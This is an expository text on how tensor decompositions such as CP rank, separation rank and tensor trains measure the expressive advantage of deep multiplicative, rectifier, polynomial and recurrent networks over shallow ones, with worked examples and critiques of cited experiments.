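Suppose there are four patches and the basis functions simply read off the M entries of each vector. The inner product ⟨x, y⟩ of two vectors multiplies their matching entries and adds up the results. Consider the function

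f = ⟨x₁, x₂⟩⟨x₃, x₄⟩.

The deep network needs M channels in its first layer. Channel i picks out entry i at every position and multiplies neighbours, giving x₁[i]x₂[i] and x₃[i]x₄[i]. A single channel in the second layer sums each of these products over i, then multiplies the two sums.

The shallow network has to multiply everything out:

f = Σᵢ Σⱼ x₁[i]·x₂[i]·x₃[j]·x₄[j].

This has M² terms. The sine of a sum showed that an expansion of this kind can be far from the shortest, but here a matricization rules out anything shorter. Put the odd-numbered inputs on the rows and the even-numbered ones on the columns. The row for x₁[i]x₃[j] and the column for x₂[k]x₄[l] meet at a 1 if i = k and j = l, and at a 0 otherwise. This is the M² × M² identity matrix, which has rank M², so the CP rank is exactly M². For M = 10, the shallow network needs 100 channels where the deep one needs ten and then one.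 A product of N/2 inner products needs M^(N/2) channels in the same way. (The matching function of the earlier sections is the case M = 2.)

Changing the basis functions would not help the shallow network, because with R channels its separation rank is at most R for any choice of functions of single patches. Larger patches could help, as merging inputs did for the matching function, but the basis functions would then have to compute the inner products.

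### The theorem

Cohen and colleagues prove that almost every deep network of this family has the same advantage. If the basis functions are linearly independent, and r is the smaller of M and the number of channels in the first hidden layer, then the CP rank is at least r^(N/2) for all settings of the deep network's weights except a set of zero volume. So if the weights are drawn at random from a continuous distribution, such as a Gaussian, then with probability one no shallow network with fewer than r^(N/2) channels can compute the same function. N has to be a power of two, but only to keep the tree simple. The widths of the later layers do not affect the bound.

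The proof again arranges the tensor as a matrix, with odd inputs on the rows and even inputs on the columns, and tracks its rank up the tree.

For a single pair of patches, the coefficients form an M × M matrix, which is a sum of rank-one matrices, one per channel. Its rank is r whenever the determinant of its top-left r × r block is nonzero. That determinant is a polynomial in the weights, and it equals 1 for one simple choice of weights. A polynomial that is not zero everywhere is zero only on a set of zero volume, so the matrix has rank r for almost all weights.

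One level up, the network multiplies the tensors of two neighbouring groups. In matrix form this is a *Kronecker product*, whose rank is the product of the two ranks. The network then adds up the channels. The determinant argument applies here too, so the addition reduces the rank only on another set of zero volume. The lower bound on the rank therefore squares at each level. With r = 10 it is 10 for two patches, 100 for four, 10,000 for eight and 100 million for sixteen.

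The bound also applies to arbitrarily close approximations. A lower bound on CP rank alone would not guarantee this, since majority has CP rank 3 but border rank 2, meaning that sums of two terms can get arbitrarily close to it. A lower bound from a matricization does guarantee it. If a matrix has rank above R, some (R + 1) × (R + 1) block of it has a nonzero determinant, which stays nonzero under small enough changes to the entries. All matrices close enough to it therefore also have rank above R, so sums of R terms cannot get arbitrarily close. The same is true of the functions, because the basis functions are linearly independent and two functions can therefore approach each other only if their coefficients do.

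### Sixteen patches

Suppose there are 16 patches, ten basis functions, ten classes, and ten channels in every hidden layer. The deep network's first hidden layer has 10 × 10 weights at each of 16 positions, or 1,600. The next three layers have 800, 400 and 200, and the class scores add another 100, for a total of 3,100. (Cohen and colleagues' simplified formula, N·M·r + N·r² + Y·r for Y classes, gives a slightly higher count of 3,300.) For almost all settings of these weights, a shallow network needs at least 100 million channels to compute the same scores. Each channel has 160 weights for the patches and ten for the classes, so the shallow network has at least 17 billion weights.

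Cohen and colleagues also compare networks of intermediate depth. These networks multiply in pairs until the last hidden layer, which multiplies everything that remains in one step. If a network stops pairing after forming eight pairs, the final step is a CP decomposition with eight inputs instead of sixteen, and the bound falls from r⁸ to r⁴. The table gives the number of channels a network needs in its last hidden layer to reproduce almost any function of the four-layer network.

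| Hidden layers | Groups multiplied in the last step | Channels needed, r = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2 | 10 |
| 3 | 4 | at least 100 |
| 2 | 8 | at least 10,000 |
| 1 | 16 | at least 100,000,000 |

Most of the increase in size comes from removing the last few layers. The number in the bottom row is the same if the network to be reproduced has two hidden layers instead of four, so even one extra layer can reduce the required size by a factor exponential in N.

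In the other direction, the increase in size is modest. To reproduce a shallow network with R channels, a deep network needs R channels in every layer. It uses the shallow network's weights in its first hidden layer and its final sum, and each weighted sum in between picks out one channel. This adds about N·R² weights. For 16 patches and ten classes, a shallow network with 1,000 channels has 170,000 weights, and the deep network that reproduces it has about 16 million, nearly all of them zero.

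### Using the same weights at every position

Convolutional networks usually apply the same weights at every position, because a pattern tends to mean the same thing wherever it appears in an image. In the shallow network, this gives a symmetric CP decomposition, which ignores the order of the patches. For example, suppose each patch is a single black or white pixel, and a channel's weighted sum is p at a white pixel and q at a black one. The channel's product is then p^w·q^(N−w), where w is the number of white pixels, so the network's output depends only on how many pixels are white.

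Sharing weights restricts the deep network less. For example, the function ⟨x₁, x₂⟩⟨x₃, x₄⟩ uses the same weights in both pairs, but swapping x₂ with x₃ changes its value. Cohen and colleagues show that the bound r^(N/2) still holds for almost all shared weights, even when the shallow network can use different weights at each position. They conclude that a deep network with shared weights can model location, but only in part. The network applies identical calculations to two neighbouring groups before multiplying the results, so swapping the groups never changes the output. If the network pools single pixels in 2 × 2 blocks, an image and its mirror image get the same scores, so the network cannot tell a "b" from a "d".

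### Which inputs interact cheaply

The theorem divides the inputs into odd and even because this splits every pair. Dividing them into first and second halves gives a much lower rank. The last multiplication in the tree joins these halves, so the function is a sum of products g(first half)·h(second half), one per channel of the last hidden layer. In the network with 16 patches and ten channels, the separation rank between the two halves is at most 10, while between odd and even patches it is almost always at least 100 million.

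A deep network with the wrong tree therefore loses its advantage. If the product of eight inner products instead pairs x₁ with x₉, x₂ with x₁₀, and so on, the separation rank between the two halves of the inputs is 10⁸. A tree that starts by multiplying neighbours then needs 100 million channels in its last hidden layer, as many as the shallow network, while a tree that starts by multiplying x₁ with x₉ needs ten channels.

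Cohen and Shashua (2016), in *Inductive Bias of Deep Convolutional Networks through Pooling Geometry*, worked this out for images, where the network pools four positions at a time. They prove that, for any division of the patches into two groups, the separation rank is almost always at least r^S, where S is the number of first-layer pooling windows that the division splits. With 2 × 2 windows, a checkerboard division splits all of them. A division into the left and right halves of the image splits none, and the separation rank is at most the number of channels in the last hidden layer. Square windows therefore let a small network represent complicated relations between neighbouring pixels but only simple ones between distant regions. This suits photographs, in which nearby pixels tend to be more closely related than distant ones.

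They tested this on 32 × 32 black-and-white images of irregular blobs with holes. One task was to decide whether a blob was nearly solid, which depends on neighbouring pixels. The other was to decide whether it was nearly symmetric between left and right, which depends on pixels far apart. Each task had 20,000 training images and 4,000 test images. One deep network used square windows, and another pooled each pixel with its mirror images across the horizontal and vertical axes. The two networks differed only in the order in which they multiply. With between 8 and 128 channels per layer, the network with square windows was clearly better at judging solidity, and the one with mirrored windows was clearly better at judging symmetry. This is good evidence that the choice of tree matters for trained networks as well as random ones, though the images were made for this test.

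Cohen and Shashua's test of the shallow network is less informative. With up to 4,096 channels, it reached about 62% accuracy on solidity and 77% on symmetry, where guessing would give 50%. All the deep networks did better, including the one with the wrong windows. The shallow network in their analysis shares its weights across positions, and its inputs here are single pixels, so it can only count white pixels and would have failed even with unlimited width. They instead attribute its low accuracy to the low separation ranks of shallow networks. A fair test of depth would have let the shallow network use different weights at each position.

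### Random weights and trained weights

The theorem covers almost all settings of the weights, but training adjusts the weights to fit the data, and the function that fits the data may be simple. AND and parity, for example, have CP rank 1, so a deep network can compute them exactly only with weights from the exceptional set of zero volume. Training that starts from random weights may never reach that set exactly, but it can get very close.

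The theorem also guarantees only that the shallow network's error is above zero, and the error can be tiny. Take 16 yes/no inputs in eight neighbouring pairs, and multiply together eight factors of the form

x₁x₂ + 0.01·(1 − x₁)(1 − x₂),

one for each pair. Each factor is 1 if both inputs are 1, 0.01 if both are 0, and 0 otherwise. With odd inputs on the rows and even inputs on the columns, the table is a diagonal matrix with 256 nonzero entries, so the CP rank is 256, exactly the theorem's bound for r = 2. But the single term x₁x₂…x₁₆ differs from the function by less than 3% of its size (the square root of the sum of its squared values). With 255 terms, the error can be as small as 10⁻¹⁶. Small changes to the deep network's weights change the function only slightly, so a whole region of weight settings, with positive volume, gives functions that a shallow network with one channel reproduces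 to within 3%.

The product of inner products behaves in the opposite way. For ⟨x₁, x₂⟩⟨x₃, x₄⟩ with M = 10, the matrix is the 100 × 100 identity, which is a sum of 100 rank-one parts of equal size, so a shallow network with 50 channels has an error of at least 71% of the size of the coefficient table. CP rank does not distinguish these cases. Cohen and Shashua use separation rank to measure how strongly a function relates two groups of inputs, but acknowledge that a function with high separation rank need not be far from a plain product.

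A classifier's answer depends only on which score is highest, so a network may not need to copy the scores accurately to give the same answers. For example, the sum x₁ + … + x_d has CP rank d, but it is positive exactly when e^(x₁)·e^(x₂)·…·e^(x_d) − 1 is positive, and that function has only two rank-one terms. A classifier that answers "yes" for positive scores gives the same answers with either function. The theorem does not limit how well a small shallow network can match a deep network's decisions.

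Comparisons of trained networks with equal numbers of weights are more relevant here. In *Tucker Decomposition Network*, Liu, Pan and Ng (2019) trained a shallow network, a hierarchical Tucker network and a third design, which stores a separate weight for every combination of channels across positions, on handwritten digits and on small colour photographs. The third design was the most accurate on both. For one comparison on digits, they cut each image into four patches and gave each network 3,834 weights, most of which read the patches. With four patches and three channels, the theorem's bound is only nine channels, so the experiment could hardly reveal an exponential advantage of depth. The third design also grows quickly with the number of patches. With three channels, it stores 81 of these combination weights per class for four patches, but 43 million for sixteen.

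### Usefulness, and networks that do not multiply

Cohen, Sharir and colleagues (2017) reply to some of these objections in *Analysis and Design of Convolutional Networks via Hierarchical Tensor Decompositions*, an overview of their own work. They concede that a network that can represent more functions does not necessarily represent more useful ones. Any network of practical size can represent only a small part of all possible functions, and what matters is whether that part contains the functions that real tasks need. They answer with the work on pooling, which identifies the interactions a deep network can represent efficiently and gives a reason to expect them in images.

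The other objection is that common networks do not multiply their inputs in this way. Cohen and colleagues reply that their networks are practical. Multiplying many numbers directly can cause numerical errors. For example, the product of 1,024 factors of 0.5 is about 6 × 10⁻³⁰⁹, which a computer working in single precision rounds to zero. They avoid this by computing with logarithms, so that products become sums, and a sum becomes the logarithm of a sum of exponentials. This gives an existing architecture, SimNets, which they report matched the best convolutional networks of the time on several image benchmarks and beat them when computing power was limited. Logarithms require positive numbers, and a decomposition with only positive weights may need more terms than one that allows subtraction. The theorem still applies, because its exceptions have zero volume in the space of all settings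 and the positive settings have positive volume.

In *Convolutional Rectifier Networks as Generalized Tensor Decompositions*, Cohen and Shashua (2016) found that depth can still save exponentially many channels in standard convolutional networks with ReLUs, but the saving no longer holds for almost all choices of weights. The 2017 overview treats this as an argument for networks that multiply, and suggests that better training methods could make them superior to standard ones. It also acknowledges that researchers had put far more work into training ReLU networks, and that a network's value depends on how well it trains as well as on what it can represent. A 2025 review by Borsoi and colleagues still notes the drawback that such results do not necessarily carry over to more common architectures.

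## How ordinary neurons compute products

An ordinary neuron never multiplies one input by another, so a network of these neurons has to use their activation functions to compute products. The number of neurons needed depends on the activation function, the number of layers and the accuracy required.

### Neurons that take powers

The simplest case is a neuron that raises its sum to a fixed power n. With n = 2 and weights p and q, it computes

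(px + qy)² = pp·xx + pq·xy + qp·yx + qq·yy.

The four coefficients are the tensor product of the weight vector (p, q) with itself. For a general n, the coefficients are the tensor product of n copies of the weight vector. A network with R such neurons in one hidden layer therefore has the coefficient tensor

w₁·(a₁ ⊗ … ⊗ a₁) + … + w_R·(a_R ⊗ … ⊗ a_R),

where ⊗ is the tensor product, aⱼ is the vector of weights into neuron j, and wⱼ is the neuron's output weight. This is a symmetric CP decomposition with one term per neuron. For networks with several outputs, Usevich, Borsoi and colleagues (2025), in *Identifiability of Deep Polynomial Neural Networks*, add one more index to the tensor, which runs over the outputs. There is still exactly one term per neuron.

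The indices have a different meaning from before. In earlier sections each index belonged to one input, but here every index runs over all the inputs, and the number of indices is the power n. The same function can therefore have two different CP ranks. As a function of x and y, xy is a single term. As a sum of squares, its coefficient matrix has rows (0, ½) and (½, 0), which has rank 2, so it takes two squaring neurons:

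xy = [(x + y)² − (x − y)²] / 4.

Conversely, (x + y)² takes one neuron but three terms, x², 2xy and y².

The formula for n inputs adds up the n-th powers of all the sums x₁ ± x₂ ± … ± x_n, each multiplied by the product of its signs, and divides the total by 2ⁿ⁻¹·n!. For three inputs,

24xyz = (x + y + z)³ − (x + y − z)³ − (x − y + z)³ + (x − y − z)³.

This works because flipping the sign of x₂ reverses both the sign in front of the power and the sign of every monomial that contains an odd power of x₂. Monomials with an even power of x₂ therefore cancel, and the others add up. The same is true of x₃ to x_n. The only monomial of degree n in which x₂ to x_n all have odd powers is x₁x₂…x_n.

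A single layer needs one neuron for each of the 2ⁿ⁻¹ choices of signs, so multiplying 20 inputs takes 524,288 neurons. A tree of pairwise products takes 38 neurons, two squaring neurons for each of 19 products, if a number without a partner can skip a layer.

No choice of weights could make the single layer small. Differentiating the product of 20 inputs by ten of them gives the product of the other ten. There are 184,756 ways to choose the ten, and these products are linearly independent. The same differentiation turns each neuron's (a·x)²⁰ into a multiple of (a·x)¹⁰, so all the network's derivatives are weighted sums of the same R functions, one per neuron. R must therefore be at least 184,756. This is a matricization bound, so it also applies to arbitrarily close approximations.

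### Other smooth activation functions

Near zero, a smooth activation function σ is close to the first few terms of its Taylor series, which is a sum of powers. Four neurons can isolate the square and so multiply two numbers:

xy ≈ [σ(h(x + y)) + σ(−h(x + y)) − σ(h(x − y)) − σ(−h(x − y))] / (4h²σ″(0)).

Adding σ(t) and σ(−t) cancels the odd powers, and the subtraction cancels the constants. The error shrinks as h gets smaller. Lin, Tegmark and Rolnick (2016), in *Why does deep and cheap learning work so well?*, extend this construction to n inputs, using 2ⁿ neurons.

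Rolnick and Tegmark (2017), in *The power of deeper networks for expressing natural functions*, prove that the smallest single hidden layer that approximates the product of n inputs has exactly 2ⁿ neurons. The theorem assumes that neurons add no constant to their sums and that the activation function σ has nonzero Taylor coefficients up to degree n. A network approximates the product here if its Taylor polynomial of degree n around the origin is exactly the product. The layer needs twice as many neurons as with pure powers because the lower powers in σ also have to cancel. A deep network needs at most 4n neurons. Grouping the inputs gives sizes in between, as the table shows for 20 inputs.

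| Hidden layers | What the layers multiply | Neurons |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | all twenty inputs at once | 1,048,576 |
| 2 | five groups of four, then the five results | 112 |
| 3 | ten pairs, then groups of three, three and four, then the three results | 80 |
| 5 | pairs throughout | 76 |

Most of the reduction in the number of neurons comes from the second layer. Rolnick and Tegmark conjecture that with k hidden layers this number must grow exponentially in the k-th root of n.

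They also state the result for approximation in the usual sense, where a fixed number of neurons must be able to come within any chosen error of the product everywhere on a cube. The construction carries over if one shrinks the inputs by a factor h and divides the output by hⁿ. The lower bound of 2ⁿ does not. Its proof assumes that a small error has small Taylor coefficients, which can fail when the hidden weights are large. For example, the activation function σ(t) = t² + sin t + cos t meets the theorem's conditions for two inputs, but

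[σ(W(x + y)) − σ(W(x − y))] / 4W²

approaches xy as W grows, using two neurons instead of four.

The smaller bound, 184,756 neurons for 20 inputs, holds for any activation function. We can prove this by averaging the network over a small neighbourhood of each point, with smooth weights that are symmetric in every coordinate. The averaging does not change x₁x₂…x_n, and each neuron remains a function of its own weighted sum. If a sequence of networks approaches the product, the derivatives of the averaged networks approach the product's derivatives. The n-th derivatives of an averaged network form a symmetric tensor with one rank-one term per neuron, so the earlier argument applies.

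These theorems don't account for the size of the weights. If the activation function is the exponential, the sum over all 2ⁿ neurons factorises, and the network computes the product of sinh(hxᵢ)/h over all inputs. With 20 inputs equal to 1 and h = 0.1, the result is 1.034, an error of about 3%. But the output weights are ±5²⁰, or about ±10¹⁴, so a million numbers of roughly that size have to cancel to leave about 1. Double-precision arithmetic makes an error of about 0.01 in each number, and together these errors are larger than the answer.

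ReLUs have no Taylor series at zero, and Rolnick and Tegmark exclude them. A ReLU network is piecewise linear, so it needs more pieces to approximate a product as the permitted error shrinks. Approximating each of the two squares in the formula for xy with N straight pieces gives an error of about 1/N² for inputs between −1 and 1. About 20 ReLUs are enough for an error of 0.01, and about 200 for 0.0001.

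Rolnick and Tegmark also trained tanh networks of various depths and widths to multiply 20 numbers between 0 and 2. The width needed for a low error fell with depth roughly as their construction predicts, and ReLU networks behaved similarly. The experiment cannot show whether a network that failed could not represent the product or only failed to learn it. The average error is also an odd measure here. The average product is 1, but half of products are below about 0.003, so a few large products dominate the average error.

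### Turning sums into products

An exponential neuron computes a rank-one function, since exp(a₁x₁ + … + a_nx_n) is the product of the factors exp(aᵢxᵢ). A layer of R such neurons is therefore a CP decomposition with R terms in which every factor is an exponential. Because of this restriction, exponential neurons need so many terms for x₁x₂…x_n, which is a single term if the factors can be any functions.

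An earlier layer can remove the restriction by taking logarithms. For positive factors,

f₁(x₁)·f₂(x₂)·…·f_n(x_n) = exp(log f₁(x₁) + … + log f_n(x_n)).

If each input has M possible values, the logarithms can be stored as M weights per input, and one exponential neuron can compute any positive rank-one function. The networks of Cohen and colleagues also use logarithms to avoid numerical errors.

Continuous inputs need extra neurons to compute the logarithms, but each of these neurons takes only one input, so their number grows in proportion to n. For example, a ReLU network can multiply 20 numbers between 0.5 and 2 to within about 2% using about 400 neurons in two hidden layers. Sixteen straight pieces per input approximate each logarithm to within 0.0005, and another 70 pieces approximate the exponential to within 1%. This result does not contradict Rolnick and Tegmark's conjecture, which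 is about networks with a fixed number of neurons that can approximate the product to any accuracy.

Many networks already end with an exponential. A classifier usually computes a score for each possible answer and applies the *softmax* function, which exponentiates the scores and divides each result by the sum of the results. If each score is a sum of contributions from separate inputs, its exponential is a product of functions of one input each. Dividing by the sum generally breaks this rank-one form, but the sum cancels in the ratio of two answers' probabilities, so this ratio is exactly a rank-one function of the inputs. Adding contributions to a score is therefore the right way to combine independent evidence. If one observation triples the odds of an answer, another doubles them and a third halves them, the network adds log 3, log 2 and −log 2, and the odds triple overall.

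Exponentiating a sum of scores produces only one rank-one term, and its factors must be positive. Parity of two yes/no inputs is a rank-one function when its values are +1 and −1, but added scores cannot classify it correctly. The total would have to be positive for the inputs (0, 1) and (1, 0) and negative for (0, 0) and (1, 1). Each of these pairs uses every contribution once, so the totals in each pair have the same sum, which cannot be both positive and negative. To represent a sum of several terms, the network must compute the exponentials internally, before the final addition.

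### Rectifier networks

The networks in the previous section pool by multiplying. Cohen and Shashua extended the theory to ReLUs and ordinary pooling by keeping the same tree and replacing the multiplication a·b in the tensor product with another operation. With ReLUs, this operation is max(a, b, 0) for max pooling and, apart from a constant factor, max(a, 0) + max(b, 0) for average pooling. A shallow network then gives what they call a generalised CP decomposition.

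If M typical patches are enough to represent the data, a network can be described by the table of its outputs on every sequence of N of these patches. With max pooling, a shallow network can produce any such table if it is wide enough. Two channels can produce a table that is 1 for one sequence and 0 for all others. The first channel outputs 1 everywhere. The second outputs 0 at each position where the patch matches the sequence and 1 elsewhere, so its maximum is 0 only if every patch matches. Subtracting the second channel's maximum from the first's gives the table. Any other table is a weighted sum of tables like this, so this construction uses two channels per entry, or 2·Mᴺ in total.

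With average pooling, even networks of unlimited width cannot represent every function. The shallow network only adds up functions of single patches, so it cannot represent a product of two such functions. The deep network's last pooling step adds a function of the first half of the patches to a function of the second half. With 16 patches of ten types, this limits the separation rank between odd and even patches to 20,000, but a typical table has a separation rank of 100 million. The problem remains when each neuron takes several patches as input, unless it takes about half of them or more.

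Cohen and Shashua prove that depth can still save exponentially many channels with max pooling. Their proof uses a constant minus the matching function, here with ten types of patch instead of yes/no inputs. Each of ten channels outputs 0 for one type of patch and 1 for the others. The maximum over a pair is 0 only if both patches are of that channel's type, so the ten maxima sum to 9 for a matching pair and 10 otherwise. The maximum of these sums over all the pairs is 9 if every pair matches and 10 otherwise.

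A shallow network with max pooling needs at least 1.25 million channels for this with 16 patches, compared with 100 million for a shallow network that multiplies. The bound is lower because one max-pooling channel can have a separation rank above 1. The maximum of eight numbers, each with ten possible values, can take at most 80 different values. Sorting the rows and columns of the channel's matrix by these values divides it into at most 80 × 80 constant blocks, so its rank is at most 80.

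The saving fails on a set of weights with positive volume, because a maximum can ignore one of its inputs. Suppose the left half of every pair outputs about 1 and the right half about 0. The maximum then ignores the right half at every level, and the network's output depends only on the first patch. Small changes to the weights do not change which half is larger, so throughout a region around these weights, a shallow network can compute the network's function with one channel. Multiplication has no such region, since both factors affect the product unless one is exactly zero.

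This difference may matter little for wide networks. Cohen and Shashua drew random weights for deep max-pooling networks with eight patches of three types, and high separation ranks became more common as they added channels. They argue, but do not prove, that the share of weight settings with an exponential advantage approaches 100% as the number of channels grows.

### Recovering the weights from derivatives

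Tensors also appear in ordinary networks without any special activation function. Consider a network with one hidden layer, f(x) = Σⱼ wⱼσ(aⱼ·x + bⱼ), where aⱼ·x is neuron j's weighted sum of the inputs and bⱼ is its constant. Each differentiation by an input brings out one weight, so the third derivative by inputs i, k and l is

Σⱼ wⱼ·σ‴(aⱼ·x + bⱼ)·aⱼ[i]·aⱼ[k]·aⱼ[l].

At any point x, the tensor of third derivatives therefore has a symmetric CP decomposition whose vectors are the neurons' weight vectors. By Kruskal's condition, the decomposition is unique if the weight vectors are linearly independent and no coefficient is zero. One can then find the direction of each weight vector from the function alone.

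Take the polynomial f = (28x³ − 21x²y + 21xy² + 7y³)/6. Its third derivatives form a 2 × 2 × 2 tensor made up of the matrices A, with rows (28, −7) and (−7, 7), and B, with rows (−7, 7) and (7, 7). The determinant test that classified OR and majority gives

det(sA + tB) = 49·(3s − t)(s + 2t).

It is zero when (s, t) is proportional to (1, 3) or (−2, 1). Each of these mixtures removes one neuron, so that neuron's weight vector must be perpendicular to (s, t). The weight vectors are therefore proportional to (3, −1) and (1, 2), and f = [(3x − y)³ + (x + 2y)³]/6.

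Second derivatives at a single point form a matrix, and matrix decompositions are not unique, so they would not be enough to determine the neurons' weights. With ten inputs, the third derivatives have 220 distinct values, so they cannot determine more than 22 neurons with ten weights each. For ReLUs, the third derivatives are zero almost everywhere.

Another method uses only first derivatives, taken at many points. For a network with several outputs, the first derivatives at one point form a matrix, and stacking the matrices for different points gives a three-index tensor. Its CP decomposition has one term per neuron, made up of the neuron's output weights, its input weights, and the slopes of its activation function at those points. The decomposition can therefore reveal unknown activation functions as well as weights. Engineers use this method to model physical systems from measurements.

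Usevich, Zniyed and colleagues (2023), in *Tensor-based two-layer decoupling of multivariate polynomial maps*, extended this method to two hidden layers. In this case the first derivatives follow a more complicated decomposition that has no reliable general algorithm, so they also used second derivatives. They tested the method on a network with three neurons in each hidden layer, using 100 sample points and assuming the output weights were known. The algorithm reached an error of about 10⁻¹⁰ from 46 of 100 random starts, and the best runs recovered the weights and the activation functions. The example is small and uses exact derivatives, which are not available from a finite set of noisy data.

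### When the function determines the network

For networks whose neurons take powers, uniqueness of the CP decomposition decides whether two different sets of weights can compute the same function. Reordering the neurons never changes the function, nor does multiplying a neuron's input weights by a constant and adjusting its output weights to compensate. Usevich and colleagues' 2025 paper proves that for almost all weights there is no other freedom in a network with one hidden layer if the power r satisfies

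r ≥ (2d₁ − min(d₁, d₂)) / (min(d₀, d₁) − 1),

where d₀, d₁ and d₂ are the numbers of inputs, hidden neurons and outputs. With ten of each, squaring is enough. With ten inputs, ten hidden neurons and one output, the power must be at least 3, since a single sum of squares is a matrix. With 50 hidden neurons and one output, it must be at least 11.

For deeper networks, Usevich and colleagues prove a weaker result. If every pair of successive weight layers meets this condition, with d₀ replaced by the smallest width up to that point, then almost every function the network can compute has only finitely many essentially different sets of weights. The result covers networks of squaring neurons that never widen from layer to layer and have at least two outputs. Usevich and colleagues conjecture that almost every function has essentially only one set of weights.

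The exceptions include simple functions. For example, a network with two layers of squaring neurons can compute the pair (x² + y²)² and (x² − y²)² in two ways. In one, the second layer receives the sums x² + y² and x² − y² and squares them. In the other, it receives x² + y² and 2xy and squares them, and the output subtracts (2xy)² from (x² + y²)² to get (x² − y²)². Nobody could tell from the function's values alone which sums a particular network uses.

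The weights are also no longer unique if the network has spare neurons, since adding one neuron to any hidden layer gives infinitely many sets of weights for the same function. The theorems therefore apply only to networks no larger than necessary, and practical networks are often larger.

In a *residual network*, each layer adds its input to its output, which leaves less freedom in the weights that compute a given function. *Polynomial Residual Networks are Generically Identifiable* (Dahlgren, Marchetti and Kohn, 2026) considers networks in which every layer has as many neurons as the network has inputs. It proves that if the activation function is a typical polynomial of degree 5 or more, almost every set of weights is the only one that computes its function. Even reordering the neurons changes the function, because each neuron's output is added to a particular input. If the activation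 function is a pure power, the only change to the weights that preserves the function is flipping the signs of a neuron's input weights, and this works only when the power is even.

The degree does not have to rise with the width or depth. For networks without these added connections, the best comparable theorem requires a degree of at least 10d² − 9d + 4 for width d, which is 914 for ten neurons per layer. This requirement may come from the method of proof more than from the networks. Dahlgren and colleagues compare the highest powers in the output, which determine the last layer's weights, then subtract that layer and repeat. They do not use CP uniqueness.

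Their theorem also has exceptions. In one of their examples, two squaring layers with weights α and β each add a multiple of x₁² to the same number, so any α and β with the same α² + β² give the same function.

Both papers use polynomials as a stand-in for other activation functions, since polynomials can approximate any continuous function on a bounded range of inputs as closely as one likes. But two networks can compute nearly the same function without having similar weights, so these uniqueness theorems do not automatically hold for ordinary activation functions.

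## How recurrent networks and transformers combine their inputs

The networks described so far take a fixed number of inputs, but text and other sequences can have any length. A *recurrent network* processes a sequence one element at a time and updates a list of numbers, its *hidden state*, after each one. A *transformer*, the design behind current language models, can use all the other elements at once when it processes each element. Both designs can multiply inputs together, so researchers have used separation rank and CP rank to measure them too.

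### Recurrent networks as tensor trains

In the simplest recurrent network that multiplies, each new hidden number is a weighted sum of products. Each product contains one old hidden number and one basis function of the new input x:

new h[b] = Σ G[a, i, b]·h[a]·φᵢ(x), summed over a and i.

For a given x, summing over i turns the weights into an r × r matrix G(x), where r is the number of hidden units. The update multiplies the hidden state by this matrix, so the output after d inputs is G₁(x₁)·G₂(x₂)·…·G_d(x_d). This is a tensor train of rank r.

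Khrulkov, Novikov and Oseledets (2017), in *Expressive power of recurrent neural networks*, prove that these networks have the same kind of advantage over shallow ones as the tree-shaped networks of Cohen and colleagues. If q is the smaller of r and the number of basis functions, the CP rank is at least q^(d/2) for almost all weights. With 16 inputs, ten basis functions and ten hidden units, this bound is again 100 million. As before, the proof needs only one example with this rank, and here it is a product of inner products of neighbouring inputs. To compute this product, the network stores the entries of x₁, combines them with x₂ into one number, multiplies that number by the entries of x₃, and so on.

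A chain of width r can always be converted into a tree of width r², but converting a tree of width r into a chain can require a width of r^(log₂(d)/2), where d is the number of inputs. For r = 10 and 1,024 inputs, that is a width of 100,000.

The theorem allows different weights at each step, whereas an ordinary recurrent network reuses the same ones. Khrulkov and colleagues conjecture that the bound also holds for shared weights, and it held in every random network they checked, all with six inputs.

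The gap was much smaller in their trained networks. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, the recurrent network's advantage in fitting the training images looked polynomial rather than exponential. The best test accuracy was 45% for the recurrent network and 20% for the shallow one. Some wider shallow networks fitted the training images worse than narrower ones, which was a failure of training, because a wider network can represent everything a narrower one can.

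### Memory of the start of a sequence

In *On the Long-Term Memory of Deep Recurrent Networks*, Levine, Sharir and colleagues (2017) use the separation rank between the first and second halves of the input to measure how strongly the end of a sequence can depend on its beginning. In a one-layer network that combines its hidden state with each new input by multiplication, the output is a weighted sum of the r hidden values at the midpoint, with weights that depend only on the second half. The output is therefore a sum of at most r products, each of a function of the first half and a function of the second, so the separation rank is at most r however long the sequence is.

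A second layer removes this limit. At every step it multiplies its hidden state by the first layer's, which still depends on the first half of the input. After ten more steps, the output can contain products of ten numbers from the first layer's hidden state at the midpoint, with repeats allowed. Ten hidden units give 92,378 such products, and longer sequences give more. *Depth Enables Long-Term Memory for Recurrent Neural Networks* (2020) proves that the rank grows combinatorially with length for two layers, and offers only a conjecture for deeper networks.

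### Recurrent networks with a CP update

With 1,024 hidden units and an alphabet of 101 characters, the weight tensor G has 106 million entries. *A Tensor Decomposition Perspective on Second-order RNNs* (2024) replaces it with a CP decomposition. Each of the R terms multiplies a weighted sum of the old hidden state by a weighted sum of the inputs, then adds a fixed multiple of the product to each new hidden value. The network also keeps the ordinary recurrent update, which adds weighted sums of the hidden state and the input. It is therefore an ordinary recurrent network when there are no product terms, and it matches the full tensor when there are enough of them.

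Adding terms lets the network represent more functions, up to the highest CP rank that a tensor of that size can have. For 64 hidden units and 101 characters, the earlier method of counting free numbers guarantees gains up to about 1,800 terms, and there are none beyond 4,096. The proof of strict gains covers networks with only the product update and a smooth, invertible activation function. It has to consider sequences of two characters because the hidden state depends on what the network has already read and so can't be chosen freely. The table of hidden states after every possible pair of characters, taken before the last activation function, has a CP rank of at most R.

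The experiments used the Penn Treebank, a standard collection of English text, and measured how well each network predicted the next character. With 1,024 hidden units, four product terms added 2% to the number of weights and closed 59% of the gap between the ordinary network and the one with the full tensor. At every total number of weights tested, the best CP network beat all the alternatives. This comparison somewhat favours the CP networks, because at a given size they have two settings to tune (the number of terms and the number of hidden units) and the others have one.

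### What depth adds to recurrent networks

*On the Role of Depth in the Expressivity of RNNs* (Lizaire, Rizvi-Martel and colleagues, 2026) starts with recurrent networks that have neither products nor activation functions. Each output is then a weighted sum of the inputs, however many layers the network has, but each layer adds a hidden state that can store inputs. L layers of n units can repeat an input at most L(n − 1) steps later. To repeat it 12 steps later, a network needs either one layer of 13 units or four layers of four units. The single layer uses fewer units but more weights, 195 against 132.

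In networks that multiply, depth also raises the degree of the polynomial they compute. After two inputs, the output of an L-layer network can contain the L-th power of the first input. Extra CP terms still help in deep networks, at least while there are fewer terms than hidden units.

Lizaire and colleagues also present a proof that one layer of products can compute some functions that no fixed-size network can compute if it applies activation functions only between layers, not from one step to the next. They argue that each multiplication would need another layer, but this depends on the activation function and is false for parity, their test case. A layer without products can count the −1s in a sequence of ±1s, and a cosine can turn the count c into cos(πc), which is the parity.

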